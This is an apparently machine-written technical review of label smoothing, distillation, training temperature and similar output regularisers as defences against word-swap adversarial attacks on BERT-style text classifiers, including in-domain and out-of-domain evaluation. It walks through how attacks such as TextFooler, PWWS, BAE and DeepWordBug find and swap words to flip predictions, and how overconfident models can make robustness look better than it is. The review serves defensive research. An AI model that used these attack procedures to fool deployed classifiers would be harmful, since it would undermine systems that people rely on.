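# Label smoothing and related output regularisers as defences against adversarial text attacks, in and out of domain

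## How word-level attacks on text classifiers work and how robustness is scored

Classifiers are ordinarily trained on targets that give all the probability to the correct class. Label smoothing softens these targets by taking a share of that probability, the smoothing factor α, and spreading it evenly over all the classes. Researchers in image recognition adopted it in the mid-2010s, and it later spread to speech recognition and machine translation. It is one of several output regularisers, which restrain a model's output probabilities by changing the training target or the loss, without changing the input text or the model's architecture.

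An adversarial attack on text is a small, deliberate edit, often a few synonym swaps, that makes a classifier mislabel a text it had labelled correctly. In an example from *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2022), changing "excitement" to "exhilaration" in a film review changed the classifier's label from negative, which was correct, to positive. Many defences train the model on attacked texts or on perturbed word vectors, which is slow. Yang and colleagues reported that label smoothing alone made most such attacks succeed less often, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that some measured gains in robustness largely vanish once the attacker corrects for the model's confidence. It is therefore unclear how much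 of the benefit of label smoothing is real, and whether it persists on text unlike the training text.

### The classifier and its probabilities

Most of the experiments use BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or a closely related model. BERT first learns from large amounts of unlabelled text by filling in hidden words. To fine-tune it, researchers add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples, such as the film-review sentences in SST-2, each marked positive or negative.

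The finished classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits l₁ … l_C of C classes into probabilities that sum to 1:

p(c) = exp(l_c) / (exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C))

Suppose a sentence gets a logit of 2 for positive and −1 for negative. The exponentials are 7.39 and 0.37, so the probabilities are 95.3% and 4.7%. The model predicts "positive" with a confidence (the highest class probability) of 95.3%.

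Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which with an ordinary target is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the true class. When the positive logit is 3 higher than the negative one, the loss is about 0.05 if the sentence is positive and about 3.05 if it is negative. Widening the gap to 6 cuts the loss on a positive sentence to about 0.0025. Because the loss never reaches zero, training keeps increasing the gap even on sentences the model already classifies correctly.

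### TextFooler, step by step

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the most widely used attack in this literature. It is designed for the black-box setting, where the attacker can submit any text to the victim model and see the predicted class and confidence scores, but cannot access the weights, gradients or training data.

TextFooler first ranks the words. It deletes each word in turn, queries the model, and records how far the probability of the true class falls. If deleting a word from the sentence above shrinks the logit gap from 3 to 2, the probability drops from 95.3% to 88.1%, and the word's importance score is 0.072. When the deletion flips the prediction, the score also includes the rise in the probability of the new class. TextFooler removes common function words such as "the" and "when" from the ranking, because replacing them tends to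 break the grammar.

The attack then takes the most important word and gathers up to 50 candidate replacements, which are the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors adjusted to place synonyms close together. It discards candidates with a different part of speech. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, a separate model, to check that the new sentence stays close in meaning to the old one.

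If any surviving candidate flips the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that lowers the true-class probability most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The search is greedy and never goes back to undo a swap. In one film review about characters in "impossibly contrived situations", the attack flipped the label by replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully".

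Jin and colleagues also measured how much the ranking matters by having the attack choose words at random while changing the same proportion of them. BERT's accuracy on film reviews after the attack was then 68.3%, compared with 11.5% when the attack used the ranking. On news topics, the figures were 80.8% and 12.5%. Most of TextFooler's strength therefore comes from choosing which words to change, which it does using the model's own probabilities.

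Later studies mostly run a reimplementation of the attack in TextAttack, an open-source library from Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020). This version differs slightly from the published description. The attack's original paper gives a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but TextAttack's code uses 0.5, with a comment that the original released code did the same. The library also lets nouns and verbs replace each other. A looser filter admits more candidates, so success rates from different implementations are not strictly comparable.

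### Other attacks, and what they read from the model

Morris and colleagues break every attack into a goal (usually to make the classifier predict any wrong label), a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method. The attacks relevant here differ mainly in where the edits come from and which signal guides the search.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduces PWWS, an attack that replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet and can also swap a name for another of the same type. PWWS first picks the best substitute for every word, then applies the substitutes in an order that combines each word's importance with the probability drop its substitute causes.

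*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and has BERT suggest replacements that fit the context. It can also insert new words. A replacement that fits the context can still change the meaning, so BAE also needs a similarity filter. In "the food was good", for example, BERT may well suggest "bad" for the last word. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT generates candidates, and ranks words by the fall in the true-class logit.

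Two other attacks misspell words. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) describe DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*. It scores words by their effect on the output, then swaps, replaces, deletes or inserts letters in the top few. A model with a fixed word list treats the result as an unknown word. Raina and colleagues list DeepWordBug as a white-box attack, though Gao and colleagues designed it to work without gradients. *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack of the same name that tries four character-level edits, such as inserting a space inside a word or replacing an "o" with a zero, and one synonym-like swap. It keeps whichever change most lowers the model's confidence in the true class. The black-box version first finds the sentences that matter most in a long document, while the white-box version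 ranks words by gradient.

*SemAttack* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) presents a fully white-box attack. It uses gradients to find a small shift in the word vectors that pushes another class's logit above the true one, then replaces words with the allowed candidates closest to the shifted vectors. The candidates can be typos, WordNet synonyms or neighbours in BERT's contextual vector space. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) optimises a probability distribution over altered texts instead of a single altered text. The objective rewards a wrong label, fluent wording and similarity to the original, and the attacker draws samples until the model misclassifies one. The attacker can then try those samples on a second model whose internals are hidden. This requires only the second model's predicted labels, whereas most black-box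 attacks on such models need continuous scores.

### Calibration and temperature

A model's owner can change those scores without changing a single prediction. Dividing every logit by a positive number T before the softmax keeps the classes in the same order but alters the confidence:

p(c; T) = exp(l_c/T) / (exp(l₁/T) + … + exp(l_C/T))

A test-time temperature is a T applied to a model after training. For the sentence with logits 2 and −1, confidence is 95.3% at T = 1, 81.8% at T = 2 and 99.8% at T = 0.5. A training temperature divides the logits only during training, and it changes what the model learns.

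A temperature is usually applied at test time to calibrate a model, which means matching its confidence to its accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, it is right on a share p of the texts it classifies with that confidence. Expected calibration error, a common measure of miscalibration, groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its size.

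Modern networks tend to be poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that miscalibration worsened even as classification errors fell, and that temperature scaling was often the most effective remedy. The method fits a single temperature T on held-out data to maximise the likelihood of the true labels. This does not change accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. The fitted T is usually above 1 because most networks are overconfident, according to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024).

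Temperature also affects what an attacker can learn. If the same model is served at T = 0.1, the deletion that shrank the logit gap from 3 to 2 now shrinks it from 30 to 20, and the true-class probability falls by about two billionths. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, both probabilities round to exactly 1, so the word's importance score is zero. TextFooler then has no basis for ranking that word above any other, although the model's predictions are unchanged. A very high temperature causes similar trouble by pushing every probability towards an even split. Raina and colleagues argue that both extremes leave black-box and white-box searches with a signal too faint or noisy to follow.

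An attacker can see whether the label has flipped at any temperature, but a saturated softmax removes the guidance towards a flip. The random-order experiment on TextFooler gives some idea of how much that loss can weaken an attack. SemAttack and the attack by Guo and colleagues compute their losses from logits, so saturation should not weaken them in the same way. Rescaled logits can still upset their balance between fooling the model and keeping the text intact.

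### Scoring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. For attack success rate, Yang and colleagues divide the number of successful adversarial texts by the number of texts the model had right beforehand; the attack skips texts that the model already gets wrong. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model still classifies correctly when the attack is over. If all the figures come from the same texts, one follows from the other two:

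accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Yang and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on SST-2. Without label smoothing, the model's clean accuracy was 91.97% and the attack's success rate was 96.38%. Accuracy under attack is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of attacks that fail, so it was 91.97% × 0.0362, or about 3.3%. With label smoothing at α = 0.45, clean accuracy was 92.09% and the attack's success rate was 88.92%, so accuracy under attack was 92.09% × 0.1108, or about 10.2%.

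The test set has 872 sentences. The ordinary model classified about 802 of them correctly, the attack flipped 773 of those, and 29 survived. For the smoothed model, the numbers are roughly 803, 714 and 89. The same results can therefore be reported as a drop of seven and a half points in attack success rate or as a threefold increase in accuracy under attack. The attack still succeeds on most sentences with either model.

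The formula can also be used to calculate the success rate from accuracy before and after an attack. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%, which implies a success rate of 1 − 11.5/86.0, or 86.6%. Not all papers use the same denominator. Wang and colleagues divide by the number of adversarial texts generated, one for each sample.

Attack success rate and accuracy under attack can rank defences in opposite order. A model with 90% clean accuracy that loses 54% of its correct answers under attack ends at 41.4%. A model with 80% clean accuracy that loses 50% of its correct answers ends at 40%, so it looks better on success rate but worse on accuracy under attack. Wang and Lin (2025) therefore warn against quoting either figure without clean accuracy in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*.

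Many studies attack 1,000 test texts or fewer to save time. With 1,000 texts, an accuracy under attack of 10% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way. Wang and Lin attack entire test sets partly for this reason.

Papers often report two secondary measures as well. The first is the query count, the average number of times an attack calls the model. A higher count suggests a harder target, but the count depends heavily on text length. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries on film-review sentences of about 20 words and 1,134 on full reviews of about 215 words. The second measure is the model's average confidence in its wrong answers on successful adversarial texts. Lower is better because low-confidence mistakes are easier to catch. But a regulariser that lowers confidence on all inputs will improve this number even if the model is no harder to fool.

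All these scores depend on the attack used. When an attack fails, one search under one set of constraints has found no adversarial text, but a better search might have found one. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on a model's robustness to the edits the attack allows. The scores also rely on the assumption that an altered text keeps its original meaning, which human readers do not always confirm.

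### Adversarial change and change of domain

Even without an attacker, a classifier may have to label out-of-domain text, which comes from a different dataset than its training text but takes the same set of labels. Yang and colleagues test three cases: training on MR and testing on SST-2, both collections of film-review sentences; training on SST-2 and testing on Yelp restaurant reviews; and training on SNLI and testing on MNLI. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI is based on image captions, while MNLI includes fiction, government reports and transcribed speech.

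An adversarial attack changes a few words in one text, chosen because changing them hurts a particular model. A change of domain alters vocabulary, subject and length across the whole test set, without targeting the model's weak points. For example, SST-2 sentences average 17 words and Yelp reviews 133, so a model trained on SST-2 and tested on Yelp must classify much longer texts than it was trained on. Such shifts tend to damage calibration as well as accuracy, according to a large 2019 comparison cited in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*.

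An out-of-domain attack combines a change of domain with word swaps. For example, the attacker takes a Yelp review that a model trained on SST-2 classifies correctly and searches for word swaps that change the model's prediction. The attack success rate excludes texts that the model misclassifies without any attack, so it is calculated over fewer texts when the change of domain lowers clean accuracy.

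## What each output regulariser changes in training

In ordinary training, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's logit and the others widens. Label smoothing changes the target so that the loss is lowest at a finite gap. Several other output regularisers keep the hard target, which gives all the probability to one class, but add a penalty to the loss, stop the loss from settling below a floor, or rescale the logits before the softmax. Researchers first used label smoothing, the confidence penalty and Flooding to raise ordinary accuracy, and only later tried them against attacks.

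### Standard label smoothing

Szegedy and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*, introduced label smoothing while training an image classifier with 1,000 classes. With C classes and a smoothing factor α, the target q is:

q(true class) = 1 − α + α/C

q(each other class) = α/C

Label smoothing with a uniform distribution spreads α evenly over all the classes, including the true one. With two classes and α = 0.45, the true class has a target probability of 0.55 + 0.225 = 0.775, and the other class has 0.225.

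Szegedy and colleagues argued that a model trained on hard targets may overfit if it learns to give full probability to every training label. They also argued that such a model becomes slow to adapt, because the gradient on each logit can never exceed 1 in size, however wide the gaps between logits have grown. Their remedy, label smoothing, has the same average effect as label noise that keeps the true label with probability 1 − α and otherwise draws a label at random from all the classes, including the true one. On their image task, α = 0.1 cut the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

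The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit of class c is p(c) − q(c), the model's probability minus the target. With a hard target, the gradient on the true class is always negative, so each training step raises that logit further. With a smoothed target, the gradient reaches zero when the probabilities match the target, which happens at a logit gap of

gap = ln(q(true) / q(other)) = ln(1 + C(1 − α)/α)

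The exact fits for a small and a large smoothing factor are:

| Classes | α | True class | Each other class | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.94 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.775 | 0.225 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.933 | 0.033 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.925 | 0.025 | 3.61 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 0.6625 | 0.1125 | 1.77 |

*Learning label smoothing for text classification* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) gives 0.1 as the usual choice of α. Yang and colleagues used 0.45 in their main experiments, which more than halves the gap for two, three or four classes. The same α allows a wider gap when there are more classes, so 0.45 restricts a film-review classifier more than a news classifier, which has more classes.

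The positive sentence with logits of 2 and −1 has a gap of 3 and, with a hard target, a loss of about 0.05. With α = 0.45 the loss is 0.72, which is higher than the 0.69 for an even split of probability between the classes. The loss is lowest, at 0.53, when the gap is 1.24, and rises to 1.35 at a gap of 6. Training therefore pulls the logits of this sentence closer together, even though the prediction is correct. The target still favours the true class, so the model learns which answer is right.

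### Adversarial label smoothing and its variants

The removed probability does not have to go to all classes equally. Goibert and Dohmatob (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing*, write the target in a general form:

q = (1 − α) · y + α · q′

Here y is the hard target and q′ is any probability distribution over the classes. Standard smoothing uses a uniform q′. Adversarial label smoothing puts all of q′ on the class with the lowest logit, and therefore the lowest predicted probability. Goibert and Dohmatob derive this from a game in which an opponent chooses the label distribution that maximises the loss, but must leave at least 1 − α on the true class. The loss for a class is minus the logarithm of its probability, so the opponent's best choice is to put the remaining α on the least likely class. The target depends on the model's current logits, so it changes during training.

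Second-best label smoothing instead gives the share to the most likely wrong class. The reasoning is that an attacker can succeed with any wrong class, including the closest. Boltzmann label smoothing spreads the share over all the wrong classes in proportion to exp(−l_c/T), so less likely classes receive more. Here T controls only how the share is divided. A T near zero gives adversarial smoothing, and a very large T gives an even spread over the wrong classes.

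Suppose a business article has logits of 3 for Business, 1 for World, 0 for Science and −1 for Sports. At α = 0.45, the targets are:

| Method | Business (true) | World | Science | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard target | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 0.6625 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Second-best | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

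With two classes, adversarial smoothing at α is the same as standard smoothing at 2α on correctly classified texts. Adversarial smoothing gives 1 − α to the true class and α to the other. Standard smoothing at 2α gives the true class 1 − 2α + 2α/2, which is also 1 − α. An α of 0.45 in adversarial smoothing produces targets of 0.55 and 0.45 and a logit gap of 0.20, compared with 1.24 under standard smoothing at the same α. An α of 0.5 would produce an even split. Wang and Lin included this value when they tuned both methods over the range 0.1 to 0.5.

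The equivalence fails on texts that the model misclassifies. The true class then has the lower logit, so the probability taken from it is returned and the target reverts to the hard label. Adversarial smoothing therefore softens a two-class model's targets only on texts it already classifies correctly.

With more than two classes, the class that receives the smoothing share can change during training. In the example, once the probability of Sports has risen, another class becomes the least likely and receives the 0.45 instead. The loss on such a text is lowest when the true class has a probability of 0.55 and the other three have 0.15 each, a logit gap of 1.30. Second-best smoothing lacks this levelling effect because it holds only the runner-up close to the true class. The remaining classes have a target of zero, so their logits can keep falling.

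Smoothing factors from different papers are not always comparable. Goibert and Dohmatob's version of standard smoothing assigns the share α only to the wrong classes. Their α of 0.45 corresponds to 0.9 for two classes and 0.6 for four in the original definition by Szegedy and colleagues.

Goibert and Dohmatob also prove that training on any of these targets is the same as training on the hard target with an added penalty:

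loss = −ln p(y) + α · (l_y − Σ q′(c) · l_c)

The bracket contains the logit of the true class y minus an average of the logits, weighted by q′. This is the gap between the true class's logit and the lowest logit under adversarial smoothing, the runner-up's logit under second-best smoothing, and the mean of all the logits under the original standard smoothing. The first term of the loss shrinks as the gap widens, while the penalty grows in proportion to the gap, and the two balance at the values given above. In a summary table in Goibert and Dohmatob's paper, some of the penalties have the opposite sign, which would reward wide gaps, but the theorem is correct.

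Other researchers have tried to make q′ reflect how similar the classes are. *Learning label smoothing for text classification* gives the example of a text about tea, for which "coffee" is a more reasonable wrong answer than "CPU". Ren and colleagues build a soft label for each class from the model's own predictions in the previous pass through the data, adding probabilities from correct predictions and subtracting those from false positives. They found little benefit on film reviews, where the two labels are opposites.

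### Penalties on confidence and on logit size

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, left the target hard and penalised confidence directly. Their case for regularising outputs was that probabilities have a natural scale, whereas the significance of one weight inside a network depends on the values of the others. They measure confidence by entropy:

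H(p) = −Σ p(c) · ln p(c)

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln C, when the classes share it equally. The confidence penalty rewards high entropy, with a strength β:

loss = −ln p(y) − β · H(p)

Szegedy and colleagues had mentioned negative entropy as an alternative to label smoothing without trying it. Pereyra and colleagues showed how closely the two are related. Label smoothing in effect adds the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform distribution to the model's distribution, a measure of how far apart they are. This measure depends on the order in which it takes the two distributions, and reversing the order yields the confidence penalty. (The equation printed in the paper subtracts the divergence, but the text correctly describes adding it.)

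The order matters most for very confident predictions. With two classes and β = 1, the confidence penalty gives the lowest loss at a logit gap of about 1.28, close to the 1.24 of label smoothing at α = 0.45. At a gap of 6, however, the gradient that reduces the gap is about 0.22 with label smoothing and only 0.012 with the confidence penalty. Entropy barely changes when nearly all the probability is on one class, so the penalty does little to correct a model that is already overconfident. The penalty also needs more tuning. In the experiments by Pereyra and colleagues, the best α was 0.1 on four tasks and 0.2 on a speech task, while the best β ranged from 0.1 for small colour photographs to 2.5 for translation.

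Logit squeezing penalises the logits themselves. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, had obtained good results with a penalty that makes the logits of different images more alike. They suspected that it worked by shrinking all the logits, so they tried penalising their size directly. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, give the loss for a batch of training examples as

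loss = Σ −ln p(y) + β · ‖Z‖

where Z holds the logits of every example in the batch and ‖Z‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

The logit squeezing penalty depends on the overall size of the logits as well as the gaps between them, whereas label smoothing depends only on the gaps. Logits of 12 and 9 give the same probabilities as logits of 2 and −1, because the softmax ignores any constant added to all of them, so label smoothing gives both pairs the same loss. Logit squeezing penalises the first pair far more heavily because its norm is 15, compared with 2.24 for the second. Once training has removed the unnecessary constant, the norm can fall further only if the gap narrows.

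Label smoothing and logit squeezing have similar effects in practice. *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports that Summers and Dinneen found label smoothing also confines logits to a small range. They combined it with mixup, which is not purely an output regulariser because it blends pairs of training inputs as well as their labels. Shafahi and colleagues combined both label smoothing and logit squeezing with random noise added to the images. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues concluded that logit squeezing by itself obstructs the attacker's search without making the model any more robust.

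### Flooding

Ishida and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, proposed Flooding, which keeps the training loss near a chosen level b. If J is the average loss over a batch, training minimises

|J − b| + b

This equals the ordinary loss as long as the loss is above b. When the loss falls below b, the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. The loss then hovers around b while the weights keep changing. In experiments by Ishida and colleagues, the model often still classified every training example correctly at the value of b that gave the best validation accuracy.

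In a two-class task, b = 0.05 corresponds to a logit gap of about 3 if all the examples in a batch are equally easy. But Flooding controls only the average loss. In a batch of 32 texts, one badly misclassified text with a loss of 1.6 can bring the average to 0.05, even if the gaps on the other 31 are enormous. Unlike label smoothing, Flooding therefore doesn't give each text its own finite gap. Wang and Lin make a related criticism of Flooding-X, a version for text. They argue that it treats all examples uniformly, so it cannot address the particular weaknesses that attacks exploit.

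### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation takes its soft targets from another network. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it from a method for compressing a large network into a small one. The defensive version keeps the second network the same size as the first. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, carried it out on text classifiers as follows:

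1. Train a first network in the ordinary way.
2. Divide its logits by a high temperature, such as T = 20, and record the resulting probabilities for every training text.
3. Train a second network on these probabilities, dividing its logits by the same temperature. Soll and colleagues gave the soft targets 90% of the weight in the loss and the hard labels 10%.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network as the classifier.

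If the first network has a logit gap of 3 on a sentence, a temperature of T = 20 reduces the gap to 0.15 and gives a soft target of 53.7% to 46.3%. This target is as soft as one from very strong label smoothing, but the second network's logits also pass through the temperature, so it needs a gap of 0.15 × 20, or 3, to match the target. At T = 1 it is then as confident as the first network. A soft target therefore does not guarantee a cautious classifier, because the classifier's confidence also depends on whether the temperature stays in place.

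Papernot and colleagues reported that distillation shrank the gradients used to build attacks by a factor of 10³⁰. A saturated softmax can cause a reduction that large, since with two classes the slope of the probability falls by that factor when the logit gap grows from zero to about 70. Goibert and Dohmatob note that a later attack by Carlini and Wagner broke the defence. On news articles, Soll and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 97% to 98% of the time with distillation and 98% without it.

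Distillation also led to the first use of label smoothing as a defence. Shafahi and colleagues credit Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, who in 2016 replaced distillation with label smoothing, which takes less computation, and observed that it made image classifiers more robust.

### High training temperature

Raina and colleagues use the temperature without the second network. They keep the hard target and apply a high T during training only. The training loss is

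loss = −ln p(y; T)

where p(y; T) is the probability of the true class at temperature T. At T = 1, a two-class model needs a logit gap of 3 to bring the loss on a text down to 0.05. At T = 10 it needs a gap of 30, and at T = 200, the setting Raina and colleagues used for film reviews, a gap of 600. A model may stop short of these values, but the direction is clear. When Raina and colleagues compared models trained at T = 1 and T = 100, the distance between the highest and lowest logits was substantially larger at T = 100.

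Label smoothing thus limits the gap between the logits, while a high training temperature widens it. Under label smoothing, the loss rises once the gap passes a fixed value. A high temperature keeps the hard target but makes each unit of gap lower the loss by less, so the model needs a larger gap to reach the same loss. On a two-class text that it fits exactly, a model trained with α = 0.45 has a confidence of 77.5%. A model trained at T = 10 until its loss reaches 0.05 is 95% confident with the temperature in place. When the temperature is removed, the logit gap of 30 brings its confidence to within about one part in ten trillion of 100%.

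Researchers nevertheless often describe both methods as "softening", and Wang and Lin credit training temperature with softening predictions and correcting overconfidence. It does soften the probabilities inside the training loss, but the finished model is more overconfident than an ordinary one unless someone recalibrates it. This overconfidence can make a model look more robust to attack than it is. For a model trained at T = 200, Raina and colleagues measured 56.6% accuracy under TextFooler, but only 26.8% when the attacker first corrected the model's confidence.

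Gradient rescaling also contributed to that model's overconfidence. Raina and colleagues rescaled the gradient to a fixed length at every training step because high temperatures otherwise reduced clean accuracy. At T = 200, this raised clean accuracy from 85.1% to 87.6%. Even at T = 1, rescaling raised average confidence on film reviews from 97.1% to nearly 100%. The published attack results for high-temperature models therefore reflect both the temperature and the rescaling.

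Wang and Lin call the fixed-temperature method TTSO and propose a variant, TTSO++, that sets a separate temperature for each text:

T = T_base + k · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy of the model's probabilities. Wang and Lin set T_base to 10 and the scaling factor k to 0.5. They write k as α, but it is unrelated to label smoothing. Because k is positive, the temperature rises when the model is uncertain. Wang and Lin also describe it this way when they discuss their results, but when they introduce the formula, they say the temperature is lower for uncertain predictions and higher for confident ones.

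With these settings, entropy changes the temperature only slightly. With two classes, entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69, so the temperature stays between 10 and 10.35. With five classes, the most in any of Wang and Lin's datasets, the temperature can reach 10.8. TTSO++ is therefore nearly the same as training at a fixed temperature of 10, and it also pushes the logits apart.

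## Theoretical reasons softened targets might reduce sensitivity

Researchers have proposed both label smoothing and a high training temperature as defences, although they have opposite effects on the logit gap. A word swap flips the label when it reduces the gap by more than its original size. Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of the gap to the model's sensitivity, which is how far an attacker's edits can move the gap.

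### The ratio of gap to sensitivity

Suppose a two-class model has a logit gap of 3 on a sentence, and each of the attacker's best swaps lowers the gap by 1.2. Two swaps leave a gap of 0.6, and a third flips the label. Now suppose label smoothing cuts the gap fourfold, to 0.75. The effect on robustness depends on how much the sensitivity falls:

| Model | Logit gap | Fall per swap | Ratio | Swaps needed |
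|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard targets | 3 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Smoothed, sensitivity falls fourfold | 0.75 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Smoothed, sensitivity falls sixfold | 0.75 | 0.2 | 3.75 | 4 |
| Smoothed, sensitivity falls twofold | 0.75 | 0.6 | 1.25 | 2 |

If the logit gap and the model's sensitivity to each swap both fall fourfold, confidence drops from 95.3% to 67.9%, but the same three swaps still change the prediction. Dividing the ordinary model's logits by a temperature of 4 at test time would have the same effect. Robustness improves only if sensitivity falls by a larger factor than the gap. At α = 0.45, a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.24, so sensitivity must fall by a factor of more than 2.4. Small improvements may not change the number of swaps needed, because a gap 2.9 times the sensitivity still takes three.

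Shafahi and colleagues derived a version of this ratio for images. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the smallest ε that turns class y into class k is roughly

ε = (l_y − l_k) / ‖∇l_y − ∇l_k‖₁

The denominator sums how fast the gap changes with each pixel. A classifier can become more robust through a wider gap, smaller gradients, or gradients that are more alike, so that an attacker who lowers the true class's logit also lowers the competing class's logit. A more general version replaces the gradient with a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast the outputs can change anywhere. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) credits Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) with using the gap and this constant to calculate a distance within which no attack can succeed.

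### Why small logits are not enough

Label smoothing shrinks a model's logits. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports logits from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.3 to 2.2 at α = 0.5. One argument for smoothing is that such small logits cannot change steeply. With a smaller range, the gap between the two classes' logits changes less between a positive text and a negative one, so its average slope is lower. But the gap itself shrinks in the same proportion, so the ratio of the gap to its average slope is unchanged.

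Limiting the range of the gap between the positive and negative logits cannot rule out a flip either. If the gap always lies between −1.24 and 1.24, one swap could still change it by 2.48, twice what is needed to flip the most confident prediction. The smoothed loss sets a target for the gap on each training text, but the gap can still change abruptly between those texts.

Shafahi and colleagues arrived at label smoothing by studying adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. They found that adversarial training shrinks the logit gap but shrinks the gradients much more, so they asked whether reducing the gap directly would also shrink the gradients. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, label smoothing did shrink the gradients, but it also shrank the gap enough to cancel the benefit, and robustness fell slightly.

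Models trained with label smoothing were much more accurate under a 40-step gradient attack when random noise was also added to the training images. Accuracy was 0% with smoothing alone at α = 0.2, about 3% with noise alone and 71% with both. Together, smoothing and noise made the gradients smaller and better aligned. Shafahi and colleagues suggest that regularisation constrains the model only on images like those in the training set, while noise extends the constraint to nearby images. Yang and colleagues tested label smoothing on text without such noise, so the strongest image results do not apply directly to their method.

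Goibert and Dohmatob also argue that smaller gradients explain the benefit of smoothing, citing Shafahi and colleagues. But their version of the formula has 1 in the numerator instead of the logit gap, so any reduction in the gradients looks like a gain in robustness, even if the gap has shrunk by the same factor.

### Where smoothing puts the decision boundary

Goibert and Dohmatob offer a second, geometric explanation. They argue that a smoothed loss penalises both overconfident and very badly misclassified examples more heavily than an ordinary loss. To avoid both penalties, the model has to place its decision boundary where there are few examples, which puts it nearer the middle of the space between the classes. A support vector machine places its boundary similarly, by maximising the distance to the nearest training examples.

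The claim about overconfident examples holds, but the claim about misclassified examples conflicts with the paper's own theorem, which rewrites smoothing as a penalty on the gap between the true class's logit and the others. If a text in a two-class task has a true-class logit 6 below the other, its loss is 6.00 with either a hard target or adversarial smoothing, and 4.65 with standard smoothing at α = 0.45. Smoothing therefore penalises this mistake no more than a hard target does.

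They illustrate the geometric idea with a linear classifier and features that carry progressively weaker signals. In a two-feature example, the class means are ±1 and ±0.25 and the standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The Bayes classifier, which is the most accurate on clean data, weights the features equally. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.25 can cancel the second feature's mean. Under their formulas, moving the weights from 1:1 to 4:1 lowers clean accuracy from 86.8% to 85.4% but raises accuracy under attack from 74.9% to 77.2%.

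Goibert and Dohmatob could not derive a simple formula for the weights that adversarial label smoothing produces. In simulations with 10 and 100 features, the method gave the stronger features more weight and was more accurate under attack than the Bayes classifier, especially when α was small.

More recent theory casts doubt on this explanation, at least for linear classifiers. *The Implicit Bias of Logit Regularization* (Beck, Bar-Sinai and Levi, 2026) starts from the known result that training with hard targets on separable data leads to the same boundary as a support vector machine, which maximises the distance to the nearest training example. With any amount of smoothing, training instead pulls the logits of all examples towards the same finite target.

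For normally distributed data, they prove that this leads to Fisher's linear discriminant, the direction in which the logits of each class vary least relative to their mean. This resembles maximising the ratio of gap to sensitivity, except that sensitivity is measured against ordinary variation within a class instead of an attacker's edits. Smoothing might therefore help more against synonyms that already vary freely in the training texts than against rare substitutes.

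In the example with fading signals, Fisher's discriminant gives the same equal weights as the Bayes classifier. The theorem also covers adversarial smoothing with α below 0.5, because its two-class loss is convex with a single minimum. So smoothing should not help in this example when data is unlimited. The gain in the simulations probably came from limited data or incomplete training.

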